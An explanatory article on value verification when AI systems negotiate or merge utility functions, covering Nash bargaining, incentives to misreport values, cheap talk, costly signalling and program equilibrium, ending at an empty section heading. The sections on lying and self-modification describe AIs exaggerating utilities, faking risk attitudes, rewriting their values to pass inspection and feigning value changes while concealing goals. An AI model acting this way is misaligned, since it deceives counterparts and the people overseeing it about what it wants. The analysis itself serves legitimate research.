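# Value verification in AI-to-AI negotiation: why it is hard to share a utility function with an agent you cannot fully inspect

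## What would two AIs be agreeing to if they shared a utility function?

Value verification, the task of checking that an agent really has the goals it claims to have, comes up when AI systems negotiate with one another. Two AIs with different goals can often both gain from a deal, but the terms each should accept depend partly on what the other wants, and they may be unable to inspect each other to find out. Much of the theory comes from economics, where bargaining between employers and unions, or between trading nations, poses a similar problem. Unlike human bargainers, two AIs might also be able to write down their goals as mathematical functions, blend the functions into one, and build a new AI that pursues the blend. "Sharing a utility function" can therefore mean showing it to the other side or adopting one in common, and this kind of deal requires both.

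### Utility functions and their scale

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A ranking alone would not be enough for bargaining, because most real choices involve risk, and an agent has to weigh a good chance of something decent against a small chance of something excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the standard way to obtain such numbers, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff is then raised until the traveller no longer cares whether they get the lottery or a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and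 Cardiff is 1. An agent with such a function acts to maximise its expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The 0 and the 1 in this procedure are arbitrary. Amsterdam could instead get 1 and Cardiff 5, and then Bangkok would get 4. In general, if *u* describes an agent's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. *Utility function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that an agent makes exactly the same choices if you multiply all its utilities by 2 or add 5 to each. The entry also warns against treating utility as a substance that the agent seeks. An agent that wants chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream, and its utility is only a measure of how strongly it wants it relative to other things.

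The arbitrary scale of a utility function does no harm for a single agent, but it matters when two agents' utilities are added together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank every option and every lottery identically, although the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their preferences do not show which of them would benefit more from a trip to Cardiff. Two AIs that want to combine their utility functions must therefore agree on a common scale first or use a method whose result does not depend on the scale.

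### A worked example

Suppose two AIs, A and B, could run a project together in three ways, X, Y and Z. Each AI sets its own utility scale, with "no deal" at 0 and its favourite outcome at 1.

| Outcome | Utility to A | Utility to B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

A's utility of 0.8 for Y means that A would be indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of no deal.

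The first row is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that either party can bring about disagreement alone, whereas every other row requires the consent of both. Neither party will therefore accept less than its disagreement payoff. For example, Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that might build a very powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on how it should behave, their fallback is to build separate systems and race each other.

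Now let A and B merge. They pick a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and build a joint successor, a new AI to which they hand their resources and which maximises

*w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B*.

With equal weights and honest reports, the successor picks Y, which has the highest sum, 1.6. It would pick Y for any *w* between 2/9 and 5/7. Above 5/7 it would pick A's favourite, X, and below 2/9 it would pick B's favourite, Z.

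The scale is a problem because B can change its units without changing its preferences or lying. Suppose B multiplies its utilities by ten, so that X, Y and Z are worth 3, 8 and 10 to it. The plain sums are now 4, 8.8 and 10.1, so an equal-weight successor would choose Z, which leaves A with 0.1.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed a rule that avoids this. The rule chooses the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains, measured from the disagreement point. In the table that is Y, with a product of 0.64. In B's new units the products become 3, 6.4 and 1, so the rule still chooses Y. The arbitrary zero doesn't affect the choice because gains are measured from the disagreement point, and the arbitrary unit doesn't affect it because changing the unit scales every product by the same factor.

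Nash did not simply postulate the product. He laid down conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, which Kıbrıs sets out as four axioms:

- no other available agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other (an agreement with this property is Pareto-optimal)
- parties in symmetrical positions get equal payoffs
- the choice of zero and unit makes no difference
- if the parties would settle on some agreement, they still settle on it after other options drop out

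Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. Without the second, the other three allow a family of weighted rules, which raise each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength.

The product rule is closely related to the merge, because the Nash bargain also maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights inversely proportional to what each party gains. In his proof, Nash rescales both utility functions so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have a sum above 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. In the table, both parties gain 0.8 from Y, so their weights are equal. In B's enlarged units, B gains 8, so A's weight must be ten times B's, and the successor still picks Y.

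Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove more generally that if the parties can also agree to lotteries between policies, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Each party's expected utility is calculated using its own beliefs. Bargaining over the weight *w* is therefore bargaining over which efficient deal to take.

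All of this needs accurate inputs, and Nash assumed that each bargainer has full knowledge of the other's tastes and preferences. Knowing only the order of those preferences would not be enough, as an example in Kıbrıs shows. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The candidate always wants a higher tariff and the Union a lower one. If both are neutral towards risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2 of the maximum. If the candidate is more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/3 of the maximum. The candidate ranks the possible tariffs in the same order in both cases. Only its attitude to gambles differs, and an outsider could not detect that from its choices among guaranteed outcomes.

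### From trade to merger

The proposal that AIs might combine their utility functions goes back at least to July 2008, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai (2008) starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the expense of getting the people who run a firm to act in its owners' interest. Dai thought AIs could merge without ongoing agency costs by creating a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only while they were building it, which seemed to him much easier than verifying what source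 code an existing AI is running. He also suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one agent, though whether merging would be that easy is still disputed.

Private information, one of the trading costs on Dai's list, is harder to eliminate by merging. The parties are still separate agents while they settle the weights and write down the utility functions, so they can hide whatever they would have hidden in a trade. The successor inherits the resulting weights and functions.

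Such a merger later became known as a "values handshake". The LessWrong page *Values handshakes* illustrates it with a story from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, in which an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one from the Andromeda Galaxy that wants thumbtacks. A war would be wasteful and might leave even the winner weak. If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they can instead merge into a single AI that turns the universe into 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

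The story leaves out the fact that weights in a utility function are not shares of the outcome. Suppose each AI's utility is proportional to the amount of its product, and all matter suits both products equally well. A successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 will then make only paperclips, because each gram of matter adds more utility that way. An actual 60–40 split requires something more, such as diminishing returns in each AI's utility or an explicit rule about shares.

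Within two months of his first message, Dai described a related case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same kind of goal for staples. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if only slightly better, and the AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept something close to a fair coin toss, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a toss between two options to the better of the two. So the toss has to happen before the successor starts pursuing either goal. Critch allows for this in his formal model, where the jointly built machine may draw a random number at the start and then follow one policy permanently.

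Differences in belief cause a separate problem. In Dai's second case, two AIs find a locked safe. Each try at the combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Alone, each would try its guess, because the expected utility of 2.7 is more than the 2 it gives up. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe shut.

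Critch and Russell work out what a jointly owned agent should do instead. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake cannot carry out this plan, because neither party's utility depends on the colour. An efficient agent has to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time it has to shift weight towards whoever predicted its observations better. The proof assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs when they create the agent. Two AIs that wanted an efficient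 merge would therefore have to disclose, and somehow check, their probabilities as well as their utility functions.

### Two kinds of assurance

An AI that enters such an agreement needs to be sure of two separate things. Value verification means checking what the counterpart wants. Action verification means checking that what the counterpart or the joint successor does will raise the AI's own utility, whatever the counterpart wants. Dai's first message relied on this difference, since he proposed inspecting a new AI during its construction to avoid having to inspect the old ones.

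The table shows what action verification can achieve by itself. Suppose A cannot check any number in B's column but can make certain that Y will happen. A knows from its own column that it will get 0.8, compared with 0 if there is no deal, whatever B's values are. But A cannot tell whether it could have done better. If X were really worth 0.7 to B, and not 0.3, the sum for X would be 1.7, an equal-weight merge would choose X, and A would get 1. B has a reason not to reveal this.

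An AI needs to know more about its counterpart's values when it can check less of its counterpart's conduct. Suppose B promises Y and then carries out the project where A cannot see it. B gets 0.8 from Y and 1 from Z, so A should expect Z, which is worth only 0.1 to A. A can predict this only from B's utilities. If B instead valued Y at 1 and Z at 0.8, it would keep the promise for its own reasons, and the deal would be worth 0.8 to A.

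Most real agreements would fall somewhere between these cases. A contract can list actions and ways to check them, but unforeseen circumstances will arise, and each party will then have to predict the other's behavior from its values. A merge solves this problem in principle, because the successor's utility function ranks every outcome, foreseen or not, and the original AIs have given up the resources they would need to act on their own. But each side must supply a complete utility function at the outset. Trade requires much less information, since a buyer and a seller can exchange goods while knowing little about each other's wants, provided that each can inspect what it receives. However, they have to inspect again with every exchange.

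Even with a perfect reading of its counterpart's present values, an AI would still need to verify the counterpart's actions. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post on merging, considers an AI that is corrigible, meaning that it lets humans shut it down or change how it functions. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way. It might report its goals with complete honesty, but people could change those goals the next day, so its counterpart would also have to know who else can control it and whether the successor would remain under that control.

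If both sides thoroughly inspected a joint successor, they would come close to complete action verification, but they could only confirm that the successor maximises the function they agreed on. A could not learn from the inspection whether the weight was a good one to accept. The successor picks Y when the weight is between 2/9 and 5/7, but that range depends on both columns of the table, and A has only B's word for the values in B's column.

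## Why can an AI not simply tell another what it values?

If A simply asks B for the values in B's column, B may have an incentive to misreport them. The joint successor will act on whatever the two AIs report, so each can change the outcome by changing its report. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s and have found that a bargainer with private information can often gain by misrepresenting it, even when both sides would be better off if neither did.

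### Why honest reports are not stable

In the three-project example, A's true values for X, Y and Z are 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and B's are 0.3, 0.8 and 1. If both report honestly and their values get equal weight, the successor picks Y.

Suppose A reports 1, 0.4 and 0. It still ranks the projects in their true order, but it exaggerates how much it prefers X. The reported sums become 1.3 for X, 1.2 for Y and 1.0 for Z, so the successor picks X. A gets 1 instead of 0.8, and B gets only 0.3. B can do the same. If A is honest and B reports 0, 0.2 and 1, the sums are 1, 1 and 1.1, and the successor picks Z, which is worth 1 to B and 0.1 to A.

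If both exaggerate, X and Z tie at 1 while Y drops to 0.6. If the successor breaks the tie with a coin flip, A can expect 0.55 and B 0.65.

| | B reports honestly | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | A 0.8, B 0.8 | A 0.1, B 1 |
| A exaggerates | A 1, B 0.3 | A 0.55, B 0.65 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. If B is honest, A gets 1 by exaggerating and 0.8 by telling the truth. If B exaggerates, A gets 0.55 by exaggerating and 0.1 by telling the truth. B faces similar payoffs. A promise to be honest would not help, because neither AI could check whether the other had kept it.

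Economists call an arrangement incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting its private information. The equal-weight merge fails this test.

In practice, A would not know how far to exaggerate. Suppose B actually valued X at 0, Y at 0.9 and Z at 1. An honest A would get Y. If A claimed to care only about X, reporting 1, 0 and 0, X and Z would tie at 1, just ahead of Y at 0.9, and A's expected payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0.55. The milder report of 1, 0.4 and 0 would do A no harm, because Y would still win. Uncertainty about the other agent's values therefore makes extreme lies risky but does little to deter moderate ones.

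### Lying about risk

Nash's product rule prevents B from changing the outcome by changing its units, but it does not stop A from gaining by misreporting its values. Suppose the parties can agree to lotteries between projects, as Nash assumed, and A again reports 1, 0.4 and 0 to an honest B. The largest product of reported gains now comes from a lottery with about a 47% chance of X and a 53% chance of Y. That lottery is worth 0.89 by A's true values, compared with 0.8 for Y. B's payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.57.

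A is lying about its attitude to gambles. An agent that values Y at 0.4 would prefer an even chance of X or nothing to a guaranteed Y, but A would actually refuse that gamble. By pretending to like risk, A makes itself look hard to satisfy with a safe compromise.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies this kind of lie for two parties who divide a single good, such as a sum of money. Everyone knows that each party wants more of the good, so they can misrepresent only their attitude to risk. Crawford and Varian found that each party's best report is the least cautious one the rules allow, whatever the other party reports (as summarised in Gómez, 2003, *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*). If the rules allow only risk-averse or risk-neutral reports, both claim to be risk-neutral and they split the good equally.

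In the tariff example, a cautious candidate country gets 1/3 of the maximum tariff if it reports its attitude to risk honestly and 1/2 if it claims to be risk-neutral, so it will claim to be risk-neutral. The European Union, which is risk-neutral, has no comparable lie under these rules and gets less than it would if both sides reported honestly. Every party submits the same report whatever its real attitude to risk, so the reports carry no information.

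An equal split is a tolerable result, but it depends on restricting the parties to cautious reports. Gómez sees no reason why an agent willing to lie would limit itself to these, so he also allows parties to claim that they enjoy risk. If their claims are too greedy to be compatible, a coin toss gives everything to one of them. There is then no single best report, and any efficient division that both parties like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its report alone. In one of his examples, which closely matches the tariff case, the cautious party could end up with anything from 1/4 to 1/2 of the total. Whichever party can credibly commit to a report first chooses the division within that range.

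With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that the result can still be respectable. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, one kind of equilibrium gives the parties roughly what they would have bought at market prices if they had equal budgets and acted on their true preferences. But Gómez points out that Sobel also found ordinary cases with other equilibria, so two AIs could not count on reaching the good one.

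### How much can cheap talk convey?

In these models a fixed rule acts on the reports, whereas in an ordinary conversation the listener decides how much to believe. Economists call statements cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them.

Suppose A controls a computer cluster and B needs part of it. Only B knows how much it needs, a number *θ* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A wants to give B exactly *θ*, but B wants a little more, *θ + b*, where *b* measures how far their interests differ. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what B gets and what that side wanted. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use these quadratic payoffs as a standard case.

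B cannot simply state its need. If A believed every statement, B would overstate its need *θ* by *b*. If A learned to subtract *b*, B would overstate it by 2*b*, and the claims would keep rising until they reached the top of the scale and A could learn nothing from them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a sender can credibly reveal when its interests differ from the receiver's. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the true value.

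Take two intervals, "low" and "high", with a cut at *x*. A responds to each message with the middle of the interval, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". If B's need is exactly *x*, it must be indifferent between the messages, or else it would lie near the cut. So the amount B wants, *x + b*, has to lie halfway between A's two responses:

*x + b = 1/4 + x/2*, which gives *x = 1/2 − 2b*.

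If *b* is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3. A gives B 0.15 if B says "low" and 0.65 if B says "high". The high interval is wider because B is tempted only to overstate its need, so a high claim has to be vague to be believable.

The cut reaches zero when the bias *b* is 1/4. At that value and above, no message B sends can affect what A does, because A cannot tell whether a claim is true or just convenient for B. B can convey more when their interests are closer. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.01 allows seven, but complete honesty is stable only when their interests are identical.

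At the other extreme, the MIT OpenCourseWare notes cover parties with fully opposed interests, where every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Talk between them is worthless. Opposite rankings alone do not make talk worthless. A and B rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, but both would be fairly happy with Y, so cheap talk might help them find it.

Negotiating the weights in a merge is a harder case, because B wants more weight for its own goals whatever they are. If some statement reliably got B more weight, B would make it whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from hearing it.

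### A limit on every procedure

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that for one basic kind of trade, no procedure can do everything the parties would want. This limit applies even if the AIs use a neutral arbitrator, sealed bids or a long series of offers to try to make honesty the better strategy.

Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller of one indivisible item. The buyer privately knows what the item is worth to it, and the seller privately knows what giving it up would cost. Both are risk-neutral about money. The value and the cost are independent of each other and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure has all of the following properties:

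- each side does best by reporting honestly if the other does too
- neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value or cost
- no outsider has to put money in
- the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does

Economists call the last property ex post efficiency, which means that the outcome is Pareto-optimal given everyone's true information.

The first property requires honesty, but it does not exclude any result that real bargainers could reach by being dishonest. If two bargainers reach a result by shading their offers in a predictable way, a neutral machine could take their true values, do the same shading for them and produce the same result. Neither would then have a reason to lie to the machine. Economists call this the revelation principle.

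The theorem holds because rewarding both sides for honesty requires outside money. A buyer has no reason to understate its value if it pays the seller's cost, because its own report then affects only whether the trade happens. Likewise, a seller has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives the buyer's full value. But the buyer then pays less than the seller receives, and someone else must supply the difference. Other payment rules can shift this shortfall but cannot remove it.

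For example, suppose A wants to buy a data centre from B, and A's value *v* and B's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever *v* exceeded *c*, the average gain would be 1/6, counting no trade as zero. The shortfall under the honest payment rule also averages 1/6, so the average subsidy would equal the entire average gain from trade.

Suppose instead that there is no subsidy and each names a price in secret. If A's offer is at least as high as B's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If B asked for exactly its cost *c*, A would do best to offer only two-thirds of its value *v*. In the standard equilibrium, both sides shade their prices, with A offering 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and B asking for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. They therefore trade only when *v* is at least 1/4 greater than *c*. If the data centre is worth 0.6 to A and costs B 0.4, A offers about 0.48 and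 B asks for about 0.52, so they don't make a trade that would have produced a total gain of 0.2.

The average gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case. The parties miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties keep 84% of the possible gains.

The theorem depends heavily on some of its conditions. If A's value were certain to be at least 0.6 and B's cost at most 0.4, they could agree on a fixed price of 0.5 without asking about each other's values. An outside subsidy can also help. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, ran a two-party bargaining experiment with a bonus for reaching a settlement. With a large enough bonus, honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Participants still shaded their bids, so changing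 the incentives may not be enough to change how bargainers behave.

Unlike the sale of a data centre, a merge covers many issues at once, and the two AIs may have no common currency for paying each other, so the theorem does not directly prove that they must lose something. But either AI can walk away, nobody outside is likely to pay them for honesty, and they may not know whether any deal would benefit both. Where these conditions hold, it would be surprising if private information caused no loss.

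### Paying to be believed

If an AI's claims about its values carry no weight because any agent could make them just as easily, it could try to back them with a costly signal. Such a signal works when only an agent with the claimed values would find it worth sending.

Suppose B knows that A is one of two types. The moderate type has A's true values of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The extreme type really values the projects at 1, 0.4 and 0. Getting X instead of Y is worth 0.2 to the moderate type and 0.6 to the extreme type. B could agree to treat A as extreme only if A first destroyed resources worth 0.3 to A. An extreme A would do so, because X minus the loss is worth 0.7 to it and Y is worth only 0.4. A moderate A would refuse, because X minus the loss is also worth 0.7 to it but Y is worth 0.8. Any loss between 0.2 and 0.6 would separate the two types.

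The signal is truthful, but sending it destroys resources. When A is extreme, X gives the two parties a total of 1.3, which falls to 1.0 after the loss. They would have received 1.2 by agreeing on Y without asking what A values. If they had a way to make payments, A could pay the 0.3 to B instead, and nothing would be wasted. But Myerson and Satterthwaite found a limit on what that kind of bargaining can achieve.

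Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* discusses a version of Sobel and Crawford's model in which the sender can "burn money" as well as talk. In the cluster example, B could prove its exact need by burning an amount equal to 2*bθ*. If B claimed slightly more than it needed, the extra amount burned would exactly cancel the gain. With a bias of 0.1, B would burn 0.1 on average. If B instead sent only the free messages "low" and "high", A would remain uncertain, but this would lower B's payoff by only about 0.03 on average. B would therefore rather be vague than burn money to be fully credible.

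Human bargainers also make sacrifices to show what they value. A union that holds out through a long strike shows that it cannot accept the employer's offer, and some theorists explain wars in a similar way. But an AI's counterpart has an extra difficulty. To interpret a sacrifice, it needs to know how much the AI values what it gave up, which is part of the utility function that the sacrifice was supposed to reveal. An AI that has no use for spare computing power, for example, loses nothing by wasting it.

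Lying can also harm the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a scale and verifiable disclosure, where an agent can withhold information but cannot lie about it, at the other. Much real communication falls in between, because a liar may lose its reputation or have to maintain a false story. An AI that expected to bargain many times might stay honest to avoid these penalties.

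Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that reputation may be a weaker restraint on an AI that can rewrite itself. Such an AI could break a promise and then visibly change its utility function so that it would hate to break another. It would therefore lose less by ruining its reputation, so others should rely less on its wish to protect that reputation.

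### Making the claim true

An AI that can rewrite itself might also try to solve the problem by giving itself a strong dislike of lying and showing others that it had done so. Miller and colleagues think AIs would face pressure to do this, because an AI that could make itself visibly honest and chose not to would look suspicious.

They also show why it might still refuse. In their example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. If the AI can lie, the attacker can't trust what it says and stays unsure, so the AI loses only some crops. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses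 it half the time. An AI that greatly fears losing the castle is therefore better off if it can lie, even though everyone knows that it can.

More troublingly, an AI might change its values to suit its bargaining position. In a simple example from a forum exchange about merging AIs, an AI demands more cake and falsely claims that it gets very angry without it. If the other side insists on checking, the AI may benefit from rewriting itself so that it does get angry, and it will then pass the check.

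The same move would work in the example of the three projects. A could adopt the values 1, 0.4 and 0 before the merge and report them honestly. However closely B inspected A, it would find that the report matched A's values. The successor would then pick X, which A's original values rate at 1, instead of a project they rate at 0.8. This is the kind of early commitment that gives one side the advantage in Gómez's model.

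Miller and colleagues describe a similar case in which two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly changed itself so that it would be miserable with less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both have done this, no split can satisfy them, and both get nothing. An AI therefore takes a serious risk if it rewrites itself without knowing what its counterpart has done.

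This strategy also has a drawback that ordinary lying does not, because an AI that rewrites its values will act on the new ones after the negotiation. Suppose that A's successor later faces a choice that matters only to A, between Y for certain and an even chance of X or nothing. By the values A adopted, the gamble is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.4, so the successor gambles. By A's original values, the gamble is still worth 0.5 but Y is worth 0.8, so gambling loses 0.3. If gains and losses add up, the 0.2 that A gained in the negotiation outweighs this expected loss as long as the chance of facing such a choice is below two-thirds. The strategy is therefore most attractive when the false values affect little besides the bargain.

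Miller and colleagues argue that it makes sense for an AI to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its original one better. This usually requires that the AI cares how other agents treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change. Their argument consists of thought experiments, and they say they are very uncertain about how an AI would alter itself for negotiations.

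In one of their cases, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks each agree to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They accept because, by their new mixed values, the extra thumbtacks make it worthwhile. The first AI ends up hating paperclips after two changes that it made willingly. It could have protected its original goal by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad for paperclips. But the more easily an AI's old values can undo its new ones, the less reason its allies have to trust the new ones.

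In the forum exchange, another participant suggested that a merge should ignore both reported and current values and use each AI's "real" utility function. The parties might reconstruct this from records of how each AI was trained, and a capable AI might also guess much of it from general knowledge. The person who raised the problem doubted this, since an equally intelligent counterpart would put as much effort into hiding its goals as others put into finding them. Its behaviour from when it was less capable might help, but a sincere change of values can look the same as getting better at hiding them.

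Even complete records might not be enough. An AI that expected to meet rivals could adopt values that would help it in a negotiation long before one began. Others would then have to decide which earlier version of its values to count in the merge. If they counted only the original values, they would ignore changes that the AI had made for good reasons.

A counterpart also cannot assume that a change is permanent. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would serve its old values better if it could convince others that it had changed when it had not. In a story that opens their paper, an AI that has adopted kinder values searches itself for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old values, in case its past self planted one and erased the memory. A counterpart would have to run the same search on a mind it knows far less well.

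## What does reading another AI's source code prove?

If an AI's statements about its values are not credible, it may be able to offer better evidence by sharing its source code, the written instructions that determine what a program does. Its counterpart could then work out how it will act without relying on its word. Open-source game theory studies such encounters, and its main results concern what two programs can achieve when each reads the other's code before acting.

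### Program equilibrium

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds, A and B, each with a final $10,000 to allocate. Each fund gets 2 units of utility for every dollar that either fund gives to fight global warming, and 3 units for every dollar it spends itself on cleaning its own town's streets. The table shows A's utility first, then B's.

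| | B gives to climate | B cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| A gives to climate | 40,000, 40,000 | 20,000, 50,000 |
| A cleans its own streets | 50,000, 20,000 | 30,000, 30,000 |

Each fund gains 10,000 by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other fund does. Both therefore clean their own streets and end up with 30,000, although they could have had 40,000 if both had given to climate. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving to climate is cooperating and cleaning one's own streets is defecting.

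In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a different version of such games, in which the players submit programs:

1. Each fund writes a program that will make the decision for it.
2. A computer collects the two programs and gives each one the text of the other.
3. The computer runs both programs, and each outputs "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The funds' money goes where the outputs direct it.

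Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, each gets 40,000. If A switches to any other program, the texts will differ and B's program will defect, so A will get at most 30,000. Neither fund can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the funds play only once.

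Mutual defection is also stable, because if both funds submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing its program alone. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the funds still have to coordinate on it.

The larger problem with exact matching is that it is brittle. If A adds a harmless comment to its program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two funds with different causes would probably have different code anyway. Two AIs built by different companies would almost certainly fail the test, however willing they were to cooperate.

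### Cooperation by proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that tries to prove something about its opponent's behaviour instead of comparing texts. The program, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), checks every string of characters up to a maximum length *k* for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

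As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that will defect, so nobody can exploit it. It can also cooperate with programs whose code looks nothing like its own.

The outcome is less obvious when two DUPOCs meet. Each will cooperate only if it first finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so the reasoning seems circular, and both searches seem bound to hit the limit without finding a proof. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% predicted defection.

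Both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that two DUPOCs will cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem's condition is met, so a proof exists and the programs find it. Critch had earlier extended the theorem to proofs of limited length, the version real programs need.

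The argument escapes the circle by using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "If the programs can verify S, they will cooperate."
2. If the programs could verify S, they could also verify that they will cooperate.
3. Verifying that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, so S is true.
4. This reasoning is itself a way to verify S, so the programs can verify S and they cooperate.

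A prediction of defection can fulfil itself in the same way. When two CUPODs ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") with large limits meet, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CUPOD cooperates by default, which makes it seem friendlier than DUPOC.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), and checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. So the two programs' searches must either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which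 is impossible because no opponent can exploit DUPOC. Both searches therefore fail, and by default DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A fund that submitted CUPOD would get 20,000. DUPOC defects even though CUPOD cooperates, because it cannot find a proof of that cooperation within the limit.

An AI can therefore be cooperative and still fail the test. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify with a limited search. If a cooperative opponent's code is too tangled to verify this way, DUPOC treats it like a defector.

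Proof search is also slow, since its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues observe that the programs will finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they try happens to be the right proof. An AI that wanted to be trusted could therefore find the proof itself and send it along with its code, and its counterpart would only have to check it.

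The result also holds without certainty. In one variant, each program cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*. When two such programs meet, the chance that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, or 80% if *q* is 0.9.

### Cooperation by simulation

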